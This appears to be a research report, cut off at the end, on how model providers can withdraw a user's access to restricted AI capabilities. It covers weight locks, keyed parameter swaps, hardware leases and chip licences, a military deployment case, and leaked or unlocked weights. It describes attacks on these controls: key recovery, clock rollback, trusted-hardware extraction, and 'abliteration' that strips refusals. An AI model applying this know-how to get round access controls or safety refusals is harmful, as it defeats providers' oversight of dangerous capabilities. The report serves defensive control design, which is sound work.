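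On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the right key produced a useful answer of the right kind for 93% to 96% of prompts, compared with 3% to 8% for a key for another role. The scrambler slowed text generation by about 40%, though Khan expects faster code to reduce this slowdown. He kept the tests small enough to run in an hour, with 20 examples for each measure of quality, so they provide little evidence of how much the lock harms the model. On the maths examples, the locked Llama model scored 67% with its key, while the original scored 94%.

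Khan recommends that the service check the user's account and then supply the role. The provider can then revoke the security firm's access to the code role without affecting anyone else. If users instead type the key themselves, everyone with the code role has the same key, so to remove one user the provider has to give all the others a new key.

Either way, the scrambler has to stay in place. If the provider gave the firm the weights and the software, the firm could delete the scrambler. The model's trained response to the key would remain, but this is another password lock that further training could probably remove.

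### Removable modules

A provider can also put the capability in a separate part of the model and load that part only for approved users. AdapterSwap (2024) stores knowledge of different subjects in separate adapters and limits which ones the system can use for each request. FlexOlmo (2025) builds a model from modules that different parties can train independently, and the operator can include or leave out each module.

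These designs fail more safely than Locket because if an adapter doesn't load, the user loses a capability instead of gaining one. But the protection depends on how well they keep the restricted capability out of the main model. Leaving out a cyber module, for example, achieves little if the main model can already write exploits.

On a hosted service, the provider revokes a user's access by no longer loading the module for that user's requests. If the provider has delivered the module as a file, the user can keep running that copy. The provider can exclude the user from the module's next release, as it would when re-keying a whole model, but with much less data to send.

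El Feghali and colleagues object that modules work against the purpose of publishing a model, because the provider has to withhold some of the weights and outside researchers can't study them. Modules also become harder to send securely as models grow. They estimate that an adapter for a 100-billion-parameter model would take up 1.9 gigabytes.

### Tiered Language Models

The Tiered Language Models design keeps everything in one public file, which runs as an ordinary model until an approved user's secret key rearranges about 5% of the parameters without changing their values.

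A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and neurons, which process the result. The key is a list of swaps between these components. One entry might swap a head in layer 2 with a head in layer 9, and another might swap two neurons in different layers. For the model with 650 million parameters, the key contains 5 head swaps and 2,742 neuron swaps.

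A provider can't add this lock to a finished model, because the model has to learn from the start to work in both arrangements of its parameters. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open model, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%.

#### Joint pretraining and private fine-tuning

In the first stage, the developer picks a random key and trains the model on public text in both arrangements. Call the parameters that the key moves S, and all the others R. Let L_pub be the model's prediction error in the public arrangement and L_key its error in the keyed one. Each training step changes the parameters to reduce these errors:

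- S changes to reduce L_key only.
- R changes to reduce ½ L_pub + ½ L_key.

The public arrangement can therefore improve only through changes to R, not S, so it comes to rely on S less. This makes it possible to change S later without much damage to the public model.

In the second stage, the developer freezes R and trains S on the private data in the keyed arrangement. Training minimises L_priv + β × D, where L_priv is the error on the private data and D measures how far the public model's predictions on public text have moved since the stage began. A larger β protects the public model better but leaves the keyed model less room to learn. In the paper, β is 0.1.

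Running both arrangements at every step roughly doubles pretraining computation. On the smaller of the two models, which has 180 million parameters, running the keyed arrangement once every 20 steps gave nearly the same result and added only about 5% to the computation. The tiered model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary one to reach the same quality on public text.

#### What the models learned behind the key

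Dangerous skills could not be tested on models this small, so the experiments used Spanish, instruction following and invented biographies as substitutes. When the 650M model trained on Spanish text, its keyed arrangement steadily improved at Spanish while the public arrangement did not. The same model then learned to follow instructions. Within 500 training steps, its keyed win rate on a standard comparison rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public arrangement's win rate fell to about 15%. The 180M model memorised 400 invented biographies, each giving a person's age, job, hobby and salary. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

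El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key for the 650M model could be encoded in as little as 12.71 KiB, compared with 11 MiB for an adapter of similar performance. For a model with 100 billion parameters, they estimate about 266 KiB. The key files they actually used are larger.

Such a small key is easy to deliver and just as easy to leak. Leaking an ordinary model means moving hundreds of gigabytes. With a locked model, everyone may already have the weights, so one approved user could unlock the capability for all of them by posting the key.

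#### Attacks on the lock

All the attack tests used the biographies and the 180M model. In one test, the attacker knew half the biographies and trained the public arrangement on them. The model learned that half perfectly but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Models that had never seen any of the biographies did equally well, so the hidden facts gave the attacker no advantage.

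This result is more encouraging for secret facts than for skills. Knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help anyone guess another's, but practice on some exploits helps with others. A better comparison for a cyber lock would measure whether the public arrangement learns to write exploits faster than a model with nothing hidden in it.

El Feghali and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew part of the key. They applied random portions of it, from 5% to 100%, and averaged 100 attempts at each size. Recall of the hidden facts stayed near zero until more than 90% of the key was in place, then rose steeply. An attacker with half the key would therefore see no sign of progress in the model's recall. The attacker might still be able to measure progress in another way, such as checking how well each trial arrangement predicts ordinary English, which the fully keyed model also does well.

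The third attack looked for parameters that the key moves. After private training, the affected neurons tend to have smaller weights, and a simple detector found them with an F1 score of about 54%. F1 combines the share of affected neurons that the detector flags with the share of flagged neurons that are affected. This narrows the search but doesn't show which neurons to swap with each other.

They acknowledge that the models are small, that none of the tests involved a truly dangerous capability, and that an attacker with a lot of computing power could try much more. They also have no mathematical proof that the key is hard to recover.

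### Revoking one of three firms

Suppose a provider publishes a tiered model in January and sends the key to the security firm, a bank and a power company. At the end of March it revokes the security firm's approval. The other two should keep their access.

The provider can't send those two a new key for the January file. The cyber skill appears only in the arrangement the model was trained to use, and a different set of swaps would probably damage the model, as it did with Qwen. The provider also can't publish an improved April model that keeps the old key, because the file is public and the security firm, which knows the key, would get the improvements too.

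To exclude the firm from later versions, the provider has to:

1. choose a new secret arrangement;
2. pretrain a model to work in both the public arrangement and the new one;
3. train the cyber skill into the new arrangement;
4. publish the new file and send the new key to the bank and the power company.

For the 650M model, pretraining took about three and a half days on eight high-end processors, and the private training on Spanish took another ten hours. A large commercial model would need far more computation. With an encrypted model, the provider could have excluded the firm from the next release by leaving one short entry out of the file's header.

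After the change, the security firm can still open the January model with the January key. It can also save the rearranged model as an ordinary file, and then it no longer needs the key. As with re-keying, the change protects only new material.

Spare keys might let a provider carry out later revocations without another pretraining run. El Feghali and colleagues pretrained one 180M model with three keys, each moving a different 5% of the parameters. They then added German behind the first key, Turkish behind the second and Spanish behind the third. They intended the keys as levels of clearance, with users at higher levels also holding the keys to the levels below, but a provider could hold the second key in reserve. After revoking the security firm's access, it could train new cyber material behind that key and send the key only to the bank and the power company. Nobody appears to have tested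 this method for revocation.

Giving every customer a separate key would not scale, because at 5% of the model each, 20 keys would take up the entire model and leave nothing for the public arrangement to rely on. The provider could instead host the model and apply the key on its own servers. Applying the key took about 2 milliseconds for the 650M model. The provider could then revoke one user's access by updating its records, but it would lose the design's main advantage, that users can run the restricted capability themselves.

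### AdaLoc

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* describes AdaLoc, which makes it much easier to send updates to some users and not to others. Its unlocking key is a list of weight positions and their values. To lock a model, the owner picks the 5% of neurons with the largest weights and sets those weights to zero. To unlock it, an authorised user writes the values back. Anyone can see where the zeros are, so the lock depends entirely on keeping the values secret.

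To improve the model, the owner trains only the weights in the key, so the locked file never changes. With earlier locks of this type, the owner trained the whole network, and the parts outside the key learned enough to work without it. After such an update, three earlier locks each left an image classifier 76% to 93% accurate for people without the key.

The same experiment with AdaLoc gave these results:

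| Image test | With the key | Without the key | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 92.60% | 10.01% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 91.26% | 10.00% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 88.88% | 1.02% | 1% |

Training only the key can reduce a model's performance. On a test of sentiment in tweets, the language model RoBERTa scored 67% instead of 74%. On CIFAR-100, however, the classifier did slightly better than one whose owner had retrained every weight.

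An outsider who has the locked model and some of the training data can recover part of its accuracy by retraining it. Retraining with 20% of the data raised accuracy to at most 28.3% on the clothing test, 26.6% on the test with ten kinds of object and 6.1% on the test with a hundred, all well below what an authorised user gets. But every model in the experiments sorts images or texts into categories, and *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* warns that the locking method may work less well on models that generate text.

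#### New values as a form of re-keying

Now suppose the same three firms use a model locked with AdaLoc.

1. In January the provider publishes the locked file and sends each firm the January values.
2. At the end of March it revokes the security firm's approval.
3. In April it trains the key weights on new material, which produces the April values.
4. It encrypts the April values separately for the bank and the power company and sends them. Both firms write the new values into the file they already have.
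5. The security firm can still run the January model, but the locked file and the January values don't tell it the April values.

This is re-keying with less data to deliver. The key is still far larger than a tiered model's key because it contains the weights themselves. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, a key containing 5% of the weights takes up about 10 gigabytes, compared with about 200 gigabytes for the full model.

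*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* recommends changing the key after each update so that an exposed key doesn't unlock later versions. It assumes protected hardware holds the values. If the firms store them as ordinary files, the bank can forward the April values to the security firm.

A lapsed user is also in a much better position than the outsider in the retraining test, who starts from a model that can only guess. The security firm still has a complete January model. If it has suitable data, it can train that model further and may come close to the April version without seeing the new values.

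### What each lock requires to cut off one user

| Lock | What the provider must change | Does the user's old copy still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models, SudoLM, Identity Lock | Train the model to respond to a new secret and send it to everyone else | Yes, with the old secret |
| Locket | The user's entry in the service's records; open sessions must also end | The user has no copy while the provider hosts the model; a stolen base model has no lock |
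| K-OTG, service supplies the role | The user's entry in the service's records | The user has no copy while the provider hosts the model; someone with a copy can remove the scrambler |
| K-OTG, users type the key | The role's key, for everyone who has that role | As above |
| AdapterSwap, FlexOlmo | Stop loading the module for that user, or leave the user out of the next release | Yes, if the provider has delivered the module |
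| Tiered Language Models | Pretrain and publish a new model with a new key, unless a spare key is available | Yes, with the old key |
| AdaLoc | Train new key values and send them only to current users | Yes, in the last version the user received |

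## Expiry enforced by hardware when the model runs offline

A customer that has decrypted a delivered model can save it as an ordinary file and run it indefinitely. To make the model stop on a set date, the provider needs some part of the customer's own machine to enforce that date against the customer. A trusted execution environment can do this by keeping the decryption key and decrypted weights out of the customer's reach and erasing both when the lease expires. Alternatively, the AI chip itself can enforce a limit by stopping once it has used up a signed allowance of computation.

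### How a provider leases a model

Suppose a client forbids the security firm from sending the client's code to an outside service, so the firm wants to run the cyber model in its own server room. The provider approves this for a year and grants 30-day leases.

1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends them to the firm with a *runtime*, the program that will run the model and enforce the lease.
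2. The firm starts the runtime in the protected part of its server. The processor computes a fingerprint of the runtime's code, which would change if anybody altered the code.
3. The provider's key server sends a random number. The runtime creates a fresh pair of keys, and the processor signs an attestation containing the fingerprint, the random number and the runtime's public key.
4. The key server checks that a genuine processor signed the attestation, that the fingerprint matches an approved version of the runtime, and that the firm's approval is current.
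5. The server encrypts the model's decryption key with the runtime's public key and sends it with a signed lease that ends in 30 days.
6. The runtime decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering prompts.
7. Before day 30, the runtime asks for a new lease. If it has none when the old one ends, it erases the decryption key and the decrypted weights, then stops.

The random number in step 3 prevents the firm from reusing an old attestation. The public key prevents an unprotected computer from gaining access by passing on a protected computer's attestation. The unprotected computer would receive the server's reply but couldn't decrypt it, because the matching private key never leaves the protected computer.

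In step 7 the runtime has to erase the decrypted weights as well as the key, because it can run the model without the key once the weights are decrypted. The encrypted file can stay on the firm's disk, where it is useless without a new lease.

An attestation identifies hardware and software but not the person using them, so if the firm's approval covers only two of its testers, the runtime also needs a login. A large model usually runs on AI accelerators as well as the main processor. The protection has to cover the accelerators and the connections between the chips, or the firm could copy the weights on their way to the accelerator.

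Cloud companies already run large models on protected hardware. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* cites Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in protected parts of Google's AI chips. Google owns both the model and the machines, but a leased model has to be protected from the owner of the machine it runs on, who can open the machine's case.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, urge caution because much of the past work on chip security protects users from outsiders, whereas controls on how people use AI chips must treat the users as possible attackers. They recommend retesting existing trusted execution environments and secure counters under that assumption, since a successful attack could also do more harm than in the current uses of these technologies.

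Developers have less experience with leasing weights than with protecting a cloud service. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) propose using trusted execution environments to tie a licence for model weights to one device, so that a customer can't move the weights to another. They believe the idea is new. The lease has no effect on a usable copy that gets out of the protected environment, although a weight lock could add a second layer of protection.

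### The customer controls the clock

A lease that ends on 31 March only works if the runtime can determine the date correctly. An ordinary program reads the time from the operating system, which the firm controls, so on 31 March the firm could set the clock back to 2 March.

The runtime can avoid this by getting the time from the provider's server, in a signed message that includes a random number the runtime has just chosen. The random number prevents the firm from reusing an old message, and the runtime can reject any reply that takes longer than a few seconds. Between messages, the runtime can measure elapsed time with a counter in the processor, if the hardware prevents the operating system from changing it.

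This works while the machine stays on. When the firm switches it off, the processor's counter usually stops, and after a restart an offline machine can't measure how long it was off. The safest rule is to treat the lease as expired after any restart and require a new one. If the decryption key exists only in protected memory, this happens automatically because the key is lost when the power goes off. The rule also means that a short power cut at an isolated site stops the model until somebody can bring a new lease.

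#### Restoring an earlier state

To survive a restart offline, the runtime has to save the key and a record of the lease in a file on disk. The processor can encrypt that file so that only the same runtime on the same machine can read it. But the firm can still copy the file without reading it and restore the old copy later.

Suppose the lease allows 720 hours (30 days) of use, and the runtime tracks the hours in a file. The firm copies the file at hour 20, runs the model until hour 700, then restores the copy. The lease now appears to have 700 hours left instead of 20, and the firm could repeat this forever.

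A *monotonic counter*, a number in hardware that can only go up, prevents this. Each hour the runtime raises the counter by one and saves the new value in the file. When the firm restores the old copy, the file contains 20 but the hardware counter reads 700, so the runtime stops. A power cut between the two updates could leave an honest firm's file one step behind, so the runtime can accept a gap of one and count the missing hour as used.

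The counter stops the firm from using the same hours twice, but it doesn't measure time while the machine is off. If the firm switches the machine on for two hours a day, its 720 hours last 360 days. That might be acceptable as a limit on total use, but it is a poor way to make access end on 31 March.

#### Clocks the customer can't change

To enforce an expiry date on a machine that restarts offline, the provider needs a clock that keeps running without mains power and that the customer can't reset. The clock could sit in a sealed case with its own battery. O'Gara and colleagues discuss backup batteries because electronic defences against tampering may stop working when the hardware has no power, and they suggest keeping the equipment powered during shipment. A lease clock would need similar precautions, and the runtime should treat a dead battery as the end of the lease.

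Authenticated satellite signals, which O'Gara and colleagues discuss as a way to verify a chip's location, could also provide the time. An isolated machine could receive them without sending anything out, which should make them easier for a secure site to accept. However, the firm could record a genuine signal on 2 March and replay it on 31 March. The machine would need a secure local clock to detect the replay, so satellite signals can correct a trusted clock but can't fully replace one.

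### How long a machine may stay offline

If a lease lets a machine run the model offline for 30 days, a user can keep using the model for up to 30 days after revocation. The runtime could check for revocation every hour while it has a connection. This would stop an honest firm's machine within the hour, but a hostile firm would disconnect its machine and use the rest of the lease. The provider could make the runtime stop whenever a check fails, but that would cut the lease from 30 days to one hour.

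The table assumes that the runtime renews its lease halfway through each term, so at least half the term is always left when an outage begins.

| Lease | Longest use after revocation | Outage the machine can always survive | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 17,520 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 730 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | about 104 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | about 24 |

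A one-day expiry period seems reasonable for a security firm with an ordinary internet connection. The model keeps working through an overnight outage, and a hostile user has much less time than a month. A ship or an isolated laboratory may need 30 days, but the provider should approve that period only if it would accept a month of use after revocation, and it should decide this before sending the weights.

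The provider can also limit how much the model produces during a lease. Suppose the firm normally generates 2 million words a month. The runtime could allow 3 million words per 30-day lease and track the total with a monotonic counter. A hostile firm could still use the model for 30 days, but it couldn't extract 100 million words. The limit would also stop an honest firm that suddenly had ten times as many clients, so the provider would need a quick way to raise it.

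A *grace period* lets the model keep running for a while after the lease ends. To a hostile user, a 25-day lease with five days' grace is the same as a 30-day lease. The grace period helps an honest user only if a change on day 25 prompts them to act. The runtime could show a warning, or it could drop the restricted capability and keep the ordinary model available. With the second option, the firm could finish writing its report but not develop another exploit.

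### Licences that count work

An offline licence avoids the clock problem by limiting how much work a chip does. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. The design is meant to let governments disable smuggled or stolen AI chips and to prevent unapproved training of dangerous models. A regulator, rather than a model provider, would issue the licences.

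The limit would be part of the chip's *firmware*, the built-in software that controls its basic operation. Each licence would be a small signed file that names one chip, includes a licence number and allows a set number of *clock cycles*, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work.

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is plausible, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
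3. It records the licence number permanently and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. As it runs, it subtracts the cycles it uses.
5. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it reports this and refuses to compute.

The regulator revokes access by ceasing to issue licences. The chip needs no network connection, because somebody can carry the licence files to it. For an isolated site, Petrie suggests that the owner could collect the chips' identity numbers and send them to the regulator by email or through a website.

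Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond fairly closely to running time. A chip at 1.7 GHz completes 1.7 billion cycles a second, so a 30-day licence (2,592,000 seconds) needs about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵, which would last about 6.8 days at that speed.

#### Stored licences

Petrie would ideally let chips store several licences so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt work. But stored licences still work after the regulator decides to stop issuing them. If the security firm starts a 30-day licence on the day it loses approval and has three more stored, it can run the chip continuously for another 120 days. In general, a chip with clock speed *f* that has just started a licence of *C* cycles and has *k* more stored can run for (*k* + 1) × *C*/*f*.

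The calendar delay can be much longer. A licence in this design has no end date, so the firm could leave the chip off for a year and then use its saved licences. Petrie's main protection against hoarding is for the regulator to issue more licences only after an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. If each chip can have only one spare licence, the firm has at most 60 days of running time after revocation instead of 120.

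Idle chips weaken this protection. If the firm owns 16 licensed chips but needs only eight to run the model, it can use up the licences on the first eight and then switch to the others. The regulator would have to compare the firm's licences with its needs, not just check each chip separately.

#### Preventing reuse

A licence would never expire if the firm could erase the licence's number from the chip. The chip therefore has to store the highest number used so far in memory that the firm can't rewrite. Petrie suggests *eFuses*, tiny components in a chip that the firmware can change once and never change back. AI chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused eFuse bits.

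If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits last about 1.9 years with 6.8-day licences or 8.2 years with 30-day licences. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator lasts about three years, which would require about 161 bits with 6.8-day licences or 37 with 30-day licences. A lack of secure memory could therefore force the regulator to issue longer licences and accept slower revocation.

Alternatively, the chip can generate a request containing new random data each time it starts, and the regulator can sign that request. An old approval won't match the new data, so the chip doesn't need a permanent record of used licences. This suits a data centre with a reliable connection, but an isolated machine would have to wait for approval after every restart.

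Restarts are a problem in the main design too, because a chip that loses power also loses whatever remained of its current licence. If the chip could save the balance in ordinary memory, the owner could restore an earlier balance, just as they could restore the runtime's old file. An honest firm that has to restart a chip on day 2 of a 30-day licence loses 28 days of running time, so it has a good reason to want spare licences.

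### A chip licence applies to every program

The security firm's chip needs the same licence to run a weather forecast as to run the cyber model. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to withdraw one capability from one user. If the firm misused the cyber model, the regulator could end its use of AI chips, but that would also stop the firm's lawful computing.

More detailed metering would help only a little. O'Gara and colleagues describe licensing systems that count resources such as memory transfers, arithmetic operations or data sent between chips, and that slow one function without stopping the whole chip. Limits on data sent between chips, for example, could interfere with training across many machines. But a model uses much the same operations to write an exploit as to fix the flaw it targets, so a hardware meter can't distinguish the two.

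The limit also applies only to chips with the mechanism, so if the firm has an ordinary copy of the weights, it can move them to an older or unlicensed chip. Vinjam and Narukulla calculate that a chip running a 70-billion-parameter model, compressed to 38 gigabytes, has to read roughly all of that data to produce each *token*, a short piece of text. An Apple M4 Max processor can read 400 gigabytes a second, so it could produce about ten tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person to use the model on a personal computer.

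Chip licences make more sense for governments that want to limit very large amounts of computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a proposed "Pause Button" for dangerous training runs, along with limits on computing power and on how many chips an owner can connect. Petrie mentions a similar use, in which regulators delay licences broadly after discovering a dangerous capability. In both cases the regulator is trying to stop a kind of activity across many organisations, so it matters less that the licence can't distinguish between individual requests.

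Intel already sells a milder form of chip licence. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept for AI chips would take about three months and a more robust version six months. Nvidia's H100 AI chip appeared to have the necessary basic security features, although it was unclear how much secure memory was free. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues described research on hardware licences for AI as still at an early stage.

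### Attacks on protected hardware

A customer who has the machine can physically attack it unobserved and for as long as they like. In 2025, academic researchers published attacks that extracted secrets from trusted execution environments using a fairly cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Some of these attacks recovered keys that sign attestations.

Stealing an attestation key could be worse than breaking into one running model. With that key, an attacker could make an unprotected computer produce an attestation that looks genuine. The provider's key server would then release the decryption key, and the attacker could decrypt the weights and save them as an ordinary file. The provider can stop accepting the stolen key once somebody discovers the theft, but it can't make the saved weights expire.

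Better equipment may make other attacks easier too. O'Gara and colleagues point to the falling price of scanning electron microscopes, which can reveal a chip's structure, and of focused ion beams, which can alter it. But newer chips have smaller parts and more layers, which can make a security component harder to find.

#### One success may be enough

Petrie argues that physical attacks might be expensive and difficult to repeat across thousands of chips. That is a good defence of chip licences as an export control, because a smuggler who needs 10,000 working chips gains little from unlocking one.

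It is a much weaker defence of leased weights, because an attacker who extracts a model from one machine can copy it to any number of others. The provider has to compare the cost of attacking one machine with the value of the model, not of one customer's access. A well-funded government might pay far more than a commercial rival for a model that could help attack power grids.

O'Gara and colleagues divide users by how much they would spend on an attack and how much they fear discovery. A security firm with contracts to protect probably won't physically tamper with its server for another month of access. Even imperfect hardware is useful for this kind of customer, because it stops accidental use and makes deliberate evasion hard to explain away. A customer who expects to disappear, or a hostile government, may not mind if the provider finds out.

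#### Making tampering harder

The hardware can sit in a case with sensors and erase its keys when they detect that somebody has opened it. Some commercial security devices already do this. A more elaborate design derives the decryption key from measurements of tiny physical variations in the case. Drilling through the case changes those measurements, so the machine can no longer produce the key. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss physically destroying the chip, including by igniting a thin reactive layer.

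These defences can damage an honest customer's work when they go wrong. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and each gives a false alarm once every ten years, it will have 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. Erasing a lease is a tolerable response to a false alarm if the provider can quickly replace it, but destroying an expensive chip is tolerable only if the chance of a real attack is unusually high.

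AI chips also produce a lot of heat and need repairs, which makes them harder to seal than a bank card. The two sides could instead keep the leased machine in a data centre run by someone they both trust, with cameras and inspections. This brings back some of the drawbacks of a hosted service. The security firm's client may already have refused to let its code leave the building, but a trusted data centre could be a reasonable compromise for less secretive customers.

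#### Old software

A flaw in the runtime or firmware may let an attacker get past the expiry without touching the hardware. Fixing the flaw helps only if the customer can't go back to the old version. For chip licences, Petrie relies on a counter that stores the lowest firmware version the chip will accept. The owner raises the counter when installing an update, then sends an attestation to show that the change worked.

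For a leased model, the key server can require the new runtime before renewing the lease. A machine already offline can keep using the flawed version until its current lease ends, or longer if the flaw lets it ignore the lease. With a 30-day lease, an attacker therefore has up to 30 days to exploit a flaw that becomes public just after a renewal. When the provider learns of a serious flaw, it can shorten new leases until customers have updated, but not those already issued to disconnected machines.

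### Stolen signing keys and failed renewals

Anyone who steals the private key that signs chip licences can create as many licences as they like. A thief who steals the manufacturer's firmware key can sign firmware that has no licence check. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, or perhaps two out of every three. A thief would then need to steal keys from more than one organisation to forge a licence.

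Recovering from the theft of the regulator's private key would be difficult for offline chips. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, so chip owners would have to install new firmware that trusts a different key. Honest owners would probably do so, but an owner with forged licences would have a strong reason to refuse. A deadline in the old firmware could force the update, but it would need a trusted clock, which Petrie's design doesn't use.

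A model provider can limit the damage from a stolen key by using different keys to sign leases and to decrypt the weights. A thief who steals only the signing key can renew the lease on a machine that already has the model, but can't decrypt the weights on a new one. If the same server holds both kinds of key, one break-in exposes both. The provider could require two servers in different places to approve each new machine, and let one server handle routine renewals.

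Renewals can also fail without an attack. The key server may break, the firm's approval may be lost by mistake, or a staff member may forget to take the new lease to an isolated site. Earlier renewal, backup servers and spare leases reduce wrongful shutdowns. Spare leases also give a hostile user more time after revocation, so the provider should count them as part of the revocation delay. A machine with a current 7-day lease and one spare can run for up to 14 days after revocation, even if the contract calls the lease weekly.

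Some work shouldn't stop abruptly even when the lease ends correctly. If the model helps a power company investigate an attack, the company needs to know in advance what will still work after the lease ends, and it may need a named backup supplier. A lease that can stop a safety-critical system with no replacement ready would be hard to justify, and the provider has little power to revoke a model that the customer can't safely lose.

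### Models on classified networks

The US military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is an unusually well-documented case of a model its maker couldn't switch off. National security users have run a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025, through companies that work with Anthropic. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* (2026), Claude ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and Pentagon staff reached it through software from Palantir, a data-analysis company.

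Anthropic's control over Claude became a legal question in 2026. The government had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government's risk assessment relied on the idea that Anthropic would keep backdoor access to Claude after deployment in a national security system.

In April, Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it couldn't manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified military networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The government later retreated from its contrary claim in a parallel case in California. In its August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in that case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California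 found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access.

According to the order, Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and it had no technical means to enforce them. It couldn't directly see how the military used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the monitoring couldn't block an answer. If the military had broken the contract, Anthropic might never have known, and even if it had known, it couldn't have cut off the installed model.

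The restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, however, stayed with the model. They mattered in the Washington case, where the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September under a different law. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating its design, even without a bad motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The judges considered it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions that the Pentagon believed its contract covered (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

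That fear applies even without a remote switch, because a provider can build a refusal into the next version before it delivers the files, even if it can't access them afterwards. The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

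The customer was able to end its own use of Claude, but it didn't do so at once. On 27 February, the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove it. Anthropic alleges in its complaint that the military used its tools in a major air attack on Iran within hours of the ban, according to CNA's *Explainer-Anthropic's case against the government* (2026). Even a customer that controls every machine may need months to stop using a model, because people have built other systems around it.

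A hardware lease would have given Anthropic a technical way to end access, but also the kind of power over military operations that the Pentagon objected to. At a meeting in February, the defence secretary told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. A military customer is therefore unlikely to accept a lease that a private company can decline to renew, especially during a conflict.

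The customer could instead run the key server inside its own isolated network. A defence ministry could give each unit a one-day lease and cut off a unit that misused the model, without contacting the provider. This would work well against a lost machine or a rogue employee. However, the provider could not use it to revoke the ministry's own access, because the ministry would control the keys. The provider could only withhold later versions and enforce the contract in court.

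## What a user can keep using after access ends

After the hypothetical security firm loses its approval on 31 March, it could still have anything from the full model to a single finished report. The table starts with the items that preserve the most capability.

| What the user keeps | What it can still do | Control that no longer helps | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypted weights | Everything the model could do | Tokens, leases and re-keying | Withhold later versions, send takedown requests, sue |
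| An unlocked or fine-tuned copy | Everything that was unlocked, plus any added skill | A new unlocking key | The same, though the copy is harder to recognise |
| A second model trained on the first one's answers | Part of the capability, and the part is hard to measure | Closing the account | Stop further collection |
| Saved answers and cached responses | Repeat answers to old questions | Refusing new requests | Clear the caches it controls |
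| Finished code and vulnerability reports | One job each | All of them | Help to fix the flaw that an exploit uses |

### Full copies of the weights

Meta's language model LLaMA is the best-known case of weights leaking despite an approval process. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent, which let users download the weights from each other. Within days, copies were also on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

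Meta asked Hugging Face on 6 March to remove those copies, and it did. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the weights, and GitHub took the script down the next day. Neither request could stop the torrent, because the files were on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them. By then a programmer had also published free software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, which made the leaked copies more useful.

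So the takedown requests removed the most convenient copies. This helps somewhat, because a company with lawyers won't build a product on a file it has to get from a torrent, but it does very little to stop someone who wants to use the model for a crime.

A copy can also become more dangerous than the model the provider hosted. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as open weights that anyone can download. Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals by "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress the internal activity that leads a model to refuse. The altered model still performed most of its normal tasks.

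Z.ai had delayed the release of those weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Those two weeks were its last chance to change its mind. Once a developer has released weights, it permanently loses the ability to withdraw them, monitor their use or ban a user, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

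### Unlocked and fine-tuned copies

A new unlocking key has no effect on an unlocked model that the user saved earlier.

Whether a user keeps a fine-tuned model depends on where the training took place. If the security firm trained the cyber model on its own past reports through the provider's service, the tuned weights are on the provider's servers, and the firm loses access to them when its approval ends. It still has the reports and can use them to train a different model. If the firm tuned a copy on its own machines, it keeps the tuned model. That copy is also harder to find if it leaks, because training changes the weights and a search for exact matches with the original file will miss it.

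### Training a second model on the answers

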